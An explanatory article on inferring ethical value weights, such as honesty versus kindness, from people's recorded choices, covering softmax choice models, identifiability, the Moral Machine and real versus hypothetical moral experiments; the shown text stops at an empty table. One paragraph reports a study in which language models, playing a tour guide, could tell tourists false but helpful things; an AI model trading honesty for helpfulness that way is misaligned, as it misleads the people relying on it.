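# Learning from human decisions how much ethical values count in different contexts, and when the result fails in new situations

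## What it means to learn ethical weights from decisions

Learning ethical weights from decisions means estimating, from a record of people's choices, how much each value counted for them. Most people care about honesty, kindness and privacy, and most have at some point traded a little of one for more of another. How much they give up depends on the person and the situation. For example, a manager who bluntly tells an employee that a report is poor may speak much more gently to a friend in hospital. The methods for estimating these weights come from economics, psychology and machine learning. Researchers use the estimates to predict choices, and some hope to build software that can make such trade-offs on a person's behalf.

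A *value* here is something people care about for its own sake or as a matter of ethics. An *ethical weight* is a number for how much one value counts relative to the others when a person makes a decision. Hardly anyone could state their own weights, which is one reason to infer them from past decisions.

### Scores, weights and context

A weight needs something to multiply. That is the *value score*, a number for how far an option serves a given value before any weight comes in. The *context* is whatever in the situation may change the weights, such as who is asking, what is at stake and where it happens. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, combined these in one line:

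A(c, e) = W(c) · G(e)

Here, e is an option and c is a context. G(e) lists the option's value scores, and W(c) lists the person's weights in that context. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the products, which gives the option's weighted score, A(c, e). Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require each weight to be between 0 and 1 and the weights to sum to 1. A person in their model can therefore ignore a value, but can't count it against an option or ignore all the values at once.

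Suppose someone has to answer a question whose honest answer will hurt. A frank reply scores 0.9 on honesty and 0.3 on kindness. A gentle reply scores 0.4 and 0.8. At work the person gives honesty a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3, and at a sickbed swaps the two weights.

| Reply | Honesty score | Kindness score | Weighted score at work | Weighted score at a sickbed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
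| Frank | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Gentle | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

At work, the frank reply scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. At the sickbed, it scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, and the gentle reply ranks above it. The ranking changes because the weights differ between the two settings, while each reply's value scores stay the same.

The assumption that scores stay the same across contexts can fail. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat scores as agreed on by a society and weights as specific to one person in one context, and they leave scores that vary with context to future work. But a frank reply may be less kind to a sick friend than to a colleague. If the kindness scores at the sickbed were 0 for the frank reply and 1 for the gentle one, the frank reply's lead would shrink from 0.20 to 0.05, even with the same weights as at work. An observer who held the scores fixed would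 attribute the whole shift to a change in the weights.

Weights also mean little without the units of the scores. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The scores are negative because they are costs. The driver counts efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, so the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway. The driver takes the highway, even though it is less efficient, because the fuel saved makes up for the lost time. If fuel were recorded in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve. The same weights of 2 and 1 would then give −4.6 for the city and −4.8 for the highway, and the driver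 would take the city route. A claim like "honesty counts twice as much as kindness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what a point of honesty and a point of kindness are.

Adding up weighted values also commits the model to the ethical view that a large enough gain on one value can make up for a loss on the other, provided both have some weight. The model can only approximate someone who would never lie, however kind the lie, by giving honesty a weight close to 1. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept this and call their model consequentialist, meaning that it judges options by what they bring about and has no place for strict duties. They also acknowledge the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that fast intuition, rather than deliberate calculation, drives most moral judgement. But they hypothesise that the weighted sum can reproduce the results of people's deliberation precisely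 enough to be useful, and they leave the test on real-world cases to later work.

### From weighted scores to choices

At work the frank reply has the higher weighted score, but a real person won't give it every time. A *choice model* is a formula that turns the weighted scores of the options into the probability that the person picks each one. The standard choice is the *softmax*:

P(e | c) = exp(β · A(c, e)) / Σ exp(β · A(c, e′))

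In words: multiply each option's weighted score by β, take the exponential, and divide by the sum of the same quantity over all the options on offer. The parameter β is the *choice sharpness*, which measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher weighted score. With only two options the formula is a form of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches, and it depends only on the gap between the two scores:

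P(frank) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (A(c, frank) − A(c, gentle))))

At work the gap is 0.72 − 0.52 = 0.20. With a sharpness of 5, the probability of a frank reply is 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.20)), or about 73%. At the sickbed the gap is −0.20, so the probability is about 27%. With a sharpness of 0, the probability would be 50% in both places. At work, it would be about 55% with a sharpness of 1 and about 98% with a sharpness of 20. Estimating weights means working backwards from the observed percentages to the numbers that produced them.

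The exponential form has two common justifications. Economists assume that an option's appeal has a part the observer can measure and a part the observer can't, and that the person always takes the option with the highest total. If the hidden parts are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, machine-learning researchers instead look for the most random pattern of behaviour that still matches the observed facts, and that pattern has the same formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and traces how they independently arrived at the same mathematics.

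The two justifications give the same numbers but explain them differently. On the economists' account, the 27 gentle replies in every hundred at work may all have had good reasons that nobody wrote down, perhaps that the colleague had just had bad news. On the other account, the person chooses somewhat randomly, and there may be no further reason to find. We can't tell from a table of choices alone which account is right, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to call some of those choices mistakes.

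Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) fitted this kind of model to moral choices on a large scale in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. They described each outcome by abstract features, such as how many of the people are old or are doctors, gave each feature a weight, and added up the weighted features. They then put the difference between the two totals into the two-option formula above. Their weights can be any size, so they also set the sharpness, which has no separate symbol.

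They also checked the model against response times, which it had not been fitted to. Across 22,451 judgements from 1,727 American respondents, people took longer on the dilemmas where the model's probability was closer to 50%, so the model's near ties do seem to be hard choices for people. This is decent evidence that the model describes how people choose, but it doesn't show that they multiply and add in their heads.

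### Estimating weights versus copying behaviour

A program could learn from the same record without any weights. If the person is frank 73% of the time at work and 27% of the time at a sickbed, the program could be frank at the same rates. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning, and it may be enough for situations that keep recurring.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers a rule that copies the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator met and picks actions at random in all others. In a changed environment, this rule can produce meaningless behaviour and may break constraints that did not exist in the original one.

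Weights give a better-founded guess. Suppose a third reply becomes available, frank but with an offer of help, which scores 0.8 on honesty and 0.6 on kindness. Nobody in the record ever gave this reply, so copying the record can't predict how often it would be chosen. Its weighted score is 0.74 at work and 0.66 at the sickbed. With sharpness 5, the model predicts that the person will choose it about 45% of the time at work and 40% at the sickbed. This prediction also relies on assumptions, including the softmax's assumption that the ratio of frank to gentle replies stays fixed when the new reply is added. In practice, a reply that resembles the frank one would probably draw most of its share from the frank one.

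The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general argument in the literature on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what an agent is trying to achieve from its sequence of actions. In that field, the "reward function" corresponds to the weighted score, and a "policy" is a rule for what to do in each situation. Arora and Doshi (2018) summarise his argument in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, because there is no straightforward way to revise it, but the same change leaves the reward function as valid as before. Andrew Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

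A second hope was that a system that had learned what people care about might serve those aims better than people do themselves. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that a copy can at best match the person it copies. In the reply example, a copy would repeat the harsh answers the person gave when tired, while a system with the right weights could leave them out if it had some way to detect that tiredness was the cause.

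Neither hope is guaranteed to hold. The third reply needed only two new scores because it was a new option in a familiar context. A new context needs new weights, and the formula A(c, e) = W(c) · G(e) does not give W(c) for a context outside the record. Someone who knows how a person talks at work and at a sickbed still has to guess how they would talk to the police. Transfer can fail even when the aims stay the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, the record fits too many reward functions to guarantee that the learned one will still recommend the right actions once actions have different consequences.

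### Where the idea came from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. This approach, known as revealed preference, was influential, but economists have largely not adopted its radical form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). The radical form would not work for learning ethical weights, because it implies that people never choose against their values. Someone who lies out of cowardice would only be showing that honesty matters little to them. Learning ethical weights requires the weaker assumption that choices are evidence about values, and sometimes poor evidence.

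The statistical tools came from the study of commuters. In the 1960s the economist Daniel McFadden reasoned that if tastes vary across a population, the attributes of the options should determine what share of people picks each one. Building on work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce, he developed the discrete choice model, which centres on the softmax. As a hard test, he used the model to predict ridership on BART, the rail system under construction around San Francisco. He recounts in Access Magazine that his team surveyed travellers before BART opened and forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

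That is about as good as a prediction for a new option gets, but McFadden says the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. So an accurate total doesn't prove that the weights behind it are accurate.

In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1976) applied the method to an institution, studying how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes. He inferred a rule that the agency behaved as if it were following, including the value it implicitly placed on indirect costs and benefits. This is close to inferring ethical weights from a record of decisions. Economists have since used inferred preferences to study policies without precedent. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had always been high, so past data could hardly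 show what a cut would do. The researchers estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and cut emissions.

Machine learning researchers took up the problem later, with the different aim of training machines. Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Four years later, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng observed that in a task like driving, it is hard to write down exactly how to trade off the different things a driver wants. Instead, they assumed that an expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, and learned from the expert's behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps,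 where researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%.

Three difficulties are more serious when these methods are applied to ethics than when they are applied to trains and roads. The first is *distribution shift*, which means that the situations in which people use the weights may differ from those in the record. Weights that fit decisions in offices and at sickbeds may be badly wrong in a courtroom. The second is that people are inconsistent and may answer the same moral question differently from one week to the next, so no set of weights accounts for everything they did. The third is that a record can contain prejudice, which a model will learn as readily as anything else. The Moral Machine's characters differ in gender, fitness and social status, and Kim and colleagues' method would turn a respondent's contempt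 for any of these groups into a weight.

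## Choosing the values to measure and the decisions to record

Researchers have to decide which values to look for and which choices to count as evidence before they can estimate any weights. The algorithms of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, start from a complete list of the values that matter in the domain. Mistakes at this stage are hard to repair later, because a model can't assign weight to a value that isn't on its list.

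### Where the list of values comes from

The best-known general list of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) recounts that he combined theory with surveys in which people from different cultures rated how important various values were to them, and analysed how the ratings were related. His original list has 56 values, such as authority and freedom, and a shorter version has ten broad ones, including security, self-direction, conformity and tradition. The analysis also produced a map that places values that support each other close together and conflicting values on opposite sides.

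Engineers still use this list. *HM-Req* (2026) presents a framework for designing systems that monitor people, such as workers on a shop floor. The people affected meet in workshops, attach Schwartz values to each requirement and briefly explain why. The engineers then look for likely conflicts between participants. In one example, the manager and the product owner get a conflict score of about 0.27, which means they probably won't clash over that requirement. A ready-made list saves work because Schwartz has already studied how its values relate to each other.

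However, general values can be remote from the decision at hand. Residents of a town choosing its energy sources can probably say whether they care more about the landscape or energy independence, but it would be much stranger to ask them whether they prefer "security" to "self-direction". Designers can instead draw the values from the people a system will affect, or from what those people write. Liscio and colleagues did the latter with their Axies method.

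In Axies, a few annotators read opinions about one subject and note the value behind each. Tens of thousands of opinions are too many to read, so a program keeps picking the one least similar in meaning to those already shown. Each annotator stops when new opinions no longer change their list. The group then merges its lists, starting with the most similar pairs of values, and writes down what holding each value means in that context.

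Two groups of three researchers tried this on about 59,000 Dutch opinions on lifting Covid-19 restrictions and 3,200 on a municipality's energy policy. Reading took each person a little over an hour, and merging took each group about two hours. Two graduate students with a background in policy then rated all the values without knowing which list each came from. They judged the values drawn from opinions on a subject more useful for decisions on that subject than Schwartz's values. But crowd workers found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy ones. The two groups' lists for the same subject also overlapped but weren't identical, so the list depends to some extent on who reads the opinions.

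A still more local method starts from people's own experiences. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), participants keep diaries of times when an AI system's behaviour bothered them. They then work out what happened, why it mattered and what was at stake. The organisers steer them away from matters of taste, such as preferring blue to brown, and from lofty terms like "fairness".

Local lists of values are less useful for predicting decisions in new situations. The weight a person gives to landscape preservation doesn't help predict what they would do in a hospital, but the weight they give to security might, if "security" means much the same thing in both places.

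### Who scores the options

Once the list of values is settled, every option needs a score for each value. According to *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), the link between a choice and a value can come from expert assessment or from combining many people's judgements. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask experts which of two options better serves a named value, such as which of two routes is more sustainable, and fit the scores to the answers. They use a person's own choices separately to find how much weight that person gives each value.

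They keep the two steps apart because choices depend only on the scores multiplied by the weights. In the earlier example, the frank reply is ahead of the gentle one by 0.5 on honesty and behind by 0.5 on kindness, so weights of 0.7 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness put it ahead by 0.20 overall. A second person might give both values a weight of 0.5, but see the frank reply as ahead by 0.7 on honesty and behind by only 0.3 on kindness. For this person the frank reply is also ahead by 0.20, so they choose it exactly as often. However many choices between these two replies an observer saw, they could not tell which person was making them. They could if they had scores from a separate source, provided the person agreed with those scores.

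People may disagree about what a value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the workload. If the experts have equal workloads in mind, a worker who carefully repays every favour may seem to care little about fairness. Asking people why they chose as they did helps. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* proposes using people's written reasons alongside their choices, with software to interpret the text and humans to help resolve conflicts between the reasons and the choices.

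### What a missing value does

Suppose a patient has asked her doctor to keep her illness secret, and her brother asks the doctor what is wrong with her. The doctor can tell him or deflect by talking about routine tests. This doctor gives honesty a weight of 0.3, kindness 0.1 and privacy 0.6, and has a choice sharpness of 5.

| Reply to the brother | Honesty score | Kindness score | Privacy score | Weighted score |
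| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell him | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Deflect | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |

The gap is −0.50, so she tells the brother about 8% of the time. An observer who knows her sharpness but lists only honesty and kindness has to explain that 8% with two weights that sum to 1, and the only pair that fits is 0 for honesty and 1 for kindness. The doctor looks indifferent to honesty, although she weights it three times as heavily as kindness.

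The mistake is harmless as long as brothers keep asking about secrets, because the wrong weights still predict the doctor's replies well. Now suppose the patient herself asks whether the treatment is working. Nothing private is at stake, so the frank and gentle answers have the same privacy score, and their other scores are as in the table. The doctor's real weights make her frank about 62% of the time, but the observer still predicts 8%.

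More conversations with brothers wouldn't reveal the error. Conversations with patients would, but the observer could easily misread them. The doctor's weights don't change with context, but fitting them to the patient conversations alone gives an honesty weight of 0.6, which makes it look as though she values honesty with patients and not with relatives. The prediction fails again when another patient gives her permission to talk to the family.

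Listing every value anyone can think of doesn't help, because if privacy and loyalty favour the same reply in every recorded case, we can't tell from the choices which of them the doctor cares about. Even Schwartz's values overlap. Crowd workers in the Axies trials gave conformity and tradition only 1.67 out of 5 for how easy they were to tell apart. It helps to find cases where the suspected value is at stake and otherwise similar cases where it isn't.

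### Four kinds of record

Hypothetical dilemmas make such cases easy to produce. The designer can write versions about the same brother with and without the secret, and put both to thousands of people. The weakness is that respondents don't face the consequences of their answers.

Answers to questions asked at the moment of decision, such as whether an app may use a phone's camera, actually take effect, and the device can log the circumstances. However, people may tap whatever dismisses the question fastest, and the record covers only the moments when someone thought to ask.

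Administrative records, such as those of university admissions or bail, contain many decisions with serious consequences. But officials keep these records for their own purposes, and may leave out both the rejected options and what the decision-maker saw in person. For example, if a hospital's notes include a call from a patient's brother but omit the patient's request for secrecy, researchers can't later add privacy to the values they measure.

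Observed actions, such as the trips in Google Maps, don't depend on self-reports, but the observer has to guess which alternatives a person considered. For example, someone who stays silent in a meeting may be protecting a confidence or may just have nothing to add.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website asks people to choose who dies in hypothetical cases where a self-driving car's brakes have failed. In one example, three passengers, including a girl, die if the car stays on course, and an athlete and his dog, crossing against the light, die if it swerves. The cases vary in the number of victims and in their gender, age, health and species. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 people to build a system that would decide such cases by simulated vote. Each person made about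 14 comparisons on average, fewer than the few dozen suggested in the paper's outline of its method, so the data describe populations much better than individuals.

Critics often call the dilemmas artificial. People rarely have to choose between two certain deaths, and anyone who did would be unlikely to know that one of the victims was a doctor. Noothigattu and colleagues would hold their vote only if no technical measure could avoid the accident and no legal rule settled the matter. Psychologists have the same argument about *trolley problems*, the older thought experiments in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* reports that dilemmas taken from historical events were more realistic and more engaging for participants than trolley problems.

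Artificial scenarios can reverse an effect, which is worse than making the answers noisier. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) moved a trolley problem into a more familiar setting, and the effect of the actor's role on people's judgements reversed. So a weight learned from the outlandish version could have the wrong sign in the familiar one.

### What people say they would do and what they do

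A few researchers have staged real moral dilemmas and compared the results with what people say they would do. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had participants choose between keeping money and reducing another person's pain. Each participant received £20 for 20 rounds. In each round, another volunteer was due to receive an electric shock, and the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken it. Paying the full £1 cancelled the shock. Participants could keep whatever they didn't spend, with a chance of multiplying it by up to ten. They watched the shocks on video, but the footage was pre-recorded and the volunteer was working with the researchers.

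The 20 people who made this choice for real kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 read a short description and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, and only 7% said they would keep anything. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% had expected the opposite, that people would be less willing to cause harm when the shocks were real. In weights estimated from the written version, money would have counted for almost nothing.

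Some of this gap may come from the wording. The written version asked people about the £20 as a whole, while the real one asked for a pound at a time, and it is probably easier to be generous once than 20 times. FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested more detailed hypothetical versions. In the most detailed one, 15 participants met the other volunteer, felt a sample shock and went through all 20 rounds with imaginary money. They kept about as much as the people in the real experiment, though with so few participants a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, a vivid hypothetical question seems to be much better evidence than a brief one.

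Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a trolley problem with mice. Each student saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. The five would get a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. Of 192 students, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of 83 others who only imagined the scene said they would.

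A constant shift like that would be easy to correct for. A more worrying result is that students' earlier answers to ten hypothetical dilemmas predicted answers about the imaginary button but not who would press the real one. These earlier answers did correlate with how fast students pressed, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

This doesn't show that hypothetical answers are worthless. Only about 30 of the 192 students did not press the button, which leaves little variation to predict, and the estimated link was in the same direction as in the imaginary version. The machine never delivered a shock, and many students suspected that it wouldn't. On average, the students were 55% sure there would be no shock. Bostyn and colleagues reply that most students felt very uncomfortable, and that the results hold without the 12 who were certain there would be no shock.

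Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, object to the deception in the mouse experiment and doubt that participants' discomfort proves they believed it. They also point to their own earlier experiment, which had the opposite result. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a meal. In the hypothetical version, 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants said they would click. When the meals were real, 80% and 49% did. Because people were more willing to act in reality than in the hypothetical version when the victims were mice, but less willing when they were children, no single correction turns hypothetical answers into accurate predictions of real decisions.

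A later experiment from the Ghent group removed the deception. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024) describes 438 participants who faced the same kind of choice, but one in which people would suffer minor, real physical harm. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports that answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas did moderately predict what participants did. This is better evidence than the mouse experiment because the harm was real and the victims were human.

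Each participant made the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the harm more evenly. Psychologists usually sort answers to such dilemmas into concern for the greater good and refusal to do harm. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises this practice for building a theory into the labels. The switchers would look inconsistent in a model with only those two values, but adding fairness as a third would explain their behaviour.

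### The objection that values are not weights

All of this assumes that values can be weighted. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that they often can't. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They might find neither option better and yet not find them equally good. Weighted scores can't represent this, because one total is always higher unless the two are equal. If the options were tied, a small moving grant should settle the choice, but it probably changes nothing for someone who can't compare them.

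Tan and colleagues also deny that a value is a simple feature of an option, like its price. To judge whether an act is helpful, you must work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act got them closer to it. Even when people do trade values off, a weight doesn't explain why they made that trade.

A defender of weights can accept much of this. Tan and colleagues propose that people evaluate the options under each value, put the evaluations on a common scale where they can, and then decide. The weighted-sum model has the same structure, with value scores, weights and a choice model, but it makes the strong assumption that a common scale always exists. A value score can summarise a complicated judgement about someone's goals. Tan and colleagues also accept that compact formulas are useful, because a bare list of past comparisons gives little guidance in a new situation. They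 consider learning such formulas suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values.

The defender still has to know where people are willing to choose. A record of forced choices can't show that, because even people with no answer had to pick something. Designers who write their own questions can at least let people answer "I can't say".

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) raises another challenge. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely means to an end. If you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend, you will check that it is open, but that isn't one of your values. Having a place for an intimate conversation may be one. To find people's values, a chatbot interviews them about what they pay attention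 to when they choose.

Under this definition, "honesty" splits into several values. One person attends to how strong the evidence for a claim is, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and another to whether their own words feel true to who they are. Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants which of two values is wiser in a given context, rather than weighing the values against each other. The wiser value may already balance competing concerns, for instance by showing when honesty should come before tact. They tried this with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, and 89.1% felt that the process represented them well.

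This is a good argument against a single honesty weight, but the finer values can each have their own weight. We can also know what people attend to without knowing what they do when two concerns conflict. If a doctor attends to both the accuracy of a prognosis and the distress it will cause, we still don't know how often she will be frank. Interviews also collect what people say about their choices, and the gap between £1.53 and £12.52 is a reason not to rely on that alone. The interviews may be most useful for drawing up the list of values, and we could then estimate the weights from recorded choices.

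## Estimating the weights from choices

To estimate someone's weights, an observer starts with the value scores and a count of how often the person picked each option. The observer then looks for the weights and choice sharpness that would produce those counts.

### Recovering a weight from two comparisons

Take again the person who gives the frank reply 73% of the time at work. Write w for the honesty weight, so that kindness has the weight 1 − w. With the scores from before, the gap between the frank and gentle replies is 0.5w − 0.5(1 − w), or w − 0.5. The two-option formula gives 73% when sharpness times the gap is about 1. All the observer learns is therefore

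β × (w − 0.5) = 1

An honesty weight of 0.7 with a sharpness of 5 satisfies this equation, but so do a weight of 0.6 with a sharpness of 10 and a weight of 1 with a sharpness of 2. Someone who cares only about honesty but chooses erratically gives the frank reply as often as someone who mildly prefers honesty and acts on that preference reliably. Observing the same choice a thousand more times would give a more precise estimate of the 73% but wouldn't distinguish these two people. The honesty weight is therefore not *identified*, meaning that the data don't narrow it to a single value.

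A second comparison solves the problem. Suppose the same person, also at work, chooses between two other replies. The franker one gains 0.2 in honesty and loses 0.6 in kindness, and the person picks it 45% of the time. The gap is now 0.2w − 0.6(1 − w), or 0.8w − 0.6, and 45% requires

β × (0.8w − 0.6) = −0.2

Dividing this equation by the earlier one removes β and leaves (0.8w − 0.6) / (w − 0.5) = −0.2. The solution is w = 0.7, and substituting it into either equation gives β = 5.

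| Honesty weight | Sharpness | Predicted frank replies, first comparison | Predicted franker replies, second comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 10 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 73% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 60% |

The second comparison helps because it trades kindness for honesty at a different rate. The franker reply loses three points of kindness for each point of honesty it gains, rather than one as in the first comparison. If it had instead gained 0.3 in honesty and lost 0.3 in kindness, the gap would have been 0.6 × (w − 0.5), and the observer would have learned nothing new about w. The method also assumes that the person has the same weight and sharpness in both comparisons.

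Observed percentages have sampling error. With 100 answers to the second comparison, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If the person chose the franker reply 40 times, the estimated weight would be 0.67 and the estimated sharpness 6. If they chose it 50 times, the estimates would be 0.75 and 4. With only 20 answers, the standard error is about 11 points, and the same calculation gives weights from 0.64 to 0.86. The sharpness estimate is affected more, falling from about 7 to 3 over that range.

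A perfectly consistent person is harder to measure than an erratic one. If someone always gave the frank reply in the first comparison and never the franker one in the second, we would know only that w lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Occasional departures from someone's usual choice show how close the decision was. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) encountered an extreme case in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* They had language models play a tour guide who could say false but helpful things to tourists picking mushrooms, and estimated one weight for helpfulness against honesty. Llama 2 often endorsed every statement or none of them, and they left those results out because the weights would have been meaningless.

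### Fitting a whole record

A real record may contain hundreds of choices, few of them repeated, so nobody can solve it two equations at a time. Researchers instead look for the weights that make the whole record most probable. The probability of the record, given some weights and a sharpness, is its *likelihood*:

L(W, β) = P(e₁ | c₁) × P(e₂ | c₂) × … × P(e_T | c_T)

Here, e₁ is the option the person chose on the first occasion, c₁ is the context at the time, and T is the number of choices. Each factor comes from the softmax. Multiplying the factors assumes that one choice doesn't affect the next, except through the weights. Programs usually add the logarithms of the factors instead, because a product of hundreds of probabilities is too small to compute reliably.

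Suppose the person made each of the two comparisons 100 times and chose the franker reply 73 times in the first and 45 times in the second. These choices are about 90 times as probable with a weight of 0.7 and a sharpness of 5 as with a weight of 1 and a sharpness of 2. They are about 100,000 times as probable as with a weight of 0.6 and a sharpness of 10.

With only a few unknowns, a program can find the best values by trying every combination on a fine grid. Liu and colleagues fitted their helpfulness weight and the sharpness together this way. With more unknowns, it is easier to estimate the product of each weight and the sharpness, which in the example is 3.5 for honesty and 1.5 for kindness. Any local maximum of the log-likelihood is then also the global maximum, so a program can start from any values and keep increasing the log-likelihood. At the maximum, the model's expected total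 score on each value equals the total for the options the person chose. The products add up to the sharpness, 5, and dividing each product by the sharpness gives the weights.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that in this standard model, each comparison depends only on the differences between the two options' features. The choices therefore give no information about the weight of a value that both options always serve equally. For example, if the two replies in every recorded pair protect privacy to the same degree, the likelihood is the same whatever the privacy weight is.

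Small records cause another problem. Someone who faced the first comparison three times and was frank each time would have the highest likelihood at an infinite sharpness. A *prior* prevents this. It is a probability distribution that says, before anyone looks at the data, which weights and sharpnesses are plausible. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood:

P(W, β | record) ∝ L(W, β) × P(W, β)

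The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The result, called the posterior, is a probability distribution over the weights, so it also shows how uncertain the estimate is. The prior hardly matters when the record of choices is long, but it may largely determine the result when the record is short.

### Weighing honesty and kindness in polite speech

The most thorough application of this method to honesty and kindness is a study of politeness, *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020). In the study, 202 people in the United States read short scenes. In one, Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. Participants saw Ann's real opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and whether she wanted to give accurate and informative feedback, make Bob feel good, or do both. They then chose the answer she would be most likely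 to give by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", which makes eight possible answers. Each participant saw all 12 combinations of opinion and goal.

The model scores each answer on three values. *Informational utility* measures how well the answer conveys Ann's opinion. It is the natural logarithm of the probability Bob gives to the true number of hearts after hearing her. An answer that leaves him 80% sure of the right number scores −0.22, and one that leaves him 10% sure scores −2.30. *Social utility* measures how good the answer makes Bob feel, and equals the rating he would expect on average after hearing it.

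*Self-presentational utility* is less obvious. Bob knows that people are sometimes just being nice, so he draws two conclusions from an answer: how good his poem was, and how much Ann cared about informing him rather than pleasing him. Ann can choose her words to influence the second conclusion. The model uses φ for the mix of motives she wants Bob to see in her, with 1 for pure information and 0 for pure kindness. The score is the logarithm of the probability that Bob gives to that mix. The total is then a weighted sum, less a small cost for longer answers:

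U = ω_inf · U_inf + ω_soc · U_soc + ω_pres · U_pres − cost

A softmax turns the totals into probabilities for the eight answers. The value scores come from this model of Bob's reasoning, which uses 51 other people's judgments of which phrases fit which ratings. Yoon and colleagues gave every combination of weights the same prior probability and estimated the weights and φ separately for each goal.

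| Goal given to the speaker | Informational weight | Social weight | Self-presentational weight | φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The social weight rises as expected, from almost zero when the goal is to inform to 0.31 when it is to be kind. Surprisingly, self-presentation has the largest weight under every goal. Comparing weights within a row requires care because informational utility is a logarithm and social utility is measured in hearts.

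When the poem was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, participants often had her say that it "wasn't terrible" or "wasn't bad". These answers are neither very informative nor very flattering. Self-presentation explains them, because they make Ann seem like someone who cares about Bob's feelings and doesn't want to mislead him completely.

To check whether all three values were needed, Yoon and colleagues also fitted every simpler version of the model and compared the versions by Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a ratio of two models' likelihoods, each averaged over all the parameter values that the prior allows rather than taken at the best fit. Adding parameters never worsens the best fit, but it can lower the average, so Bayes factors penalize a model that could fit almost any data.

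| Values in the model | Variation explained | Log Bayes factor against the full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
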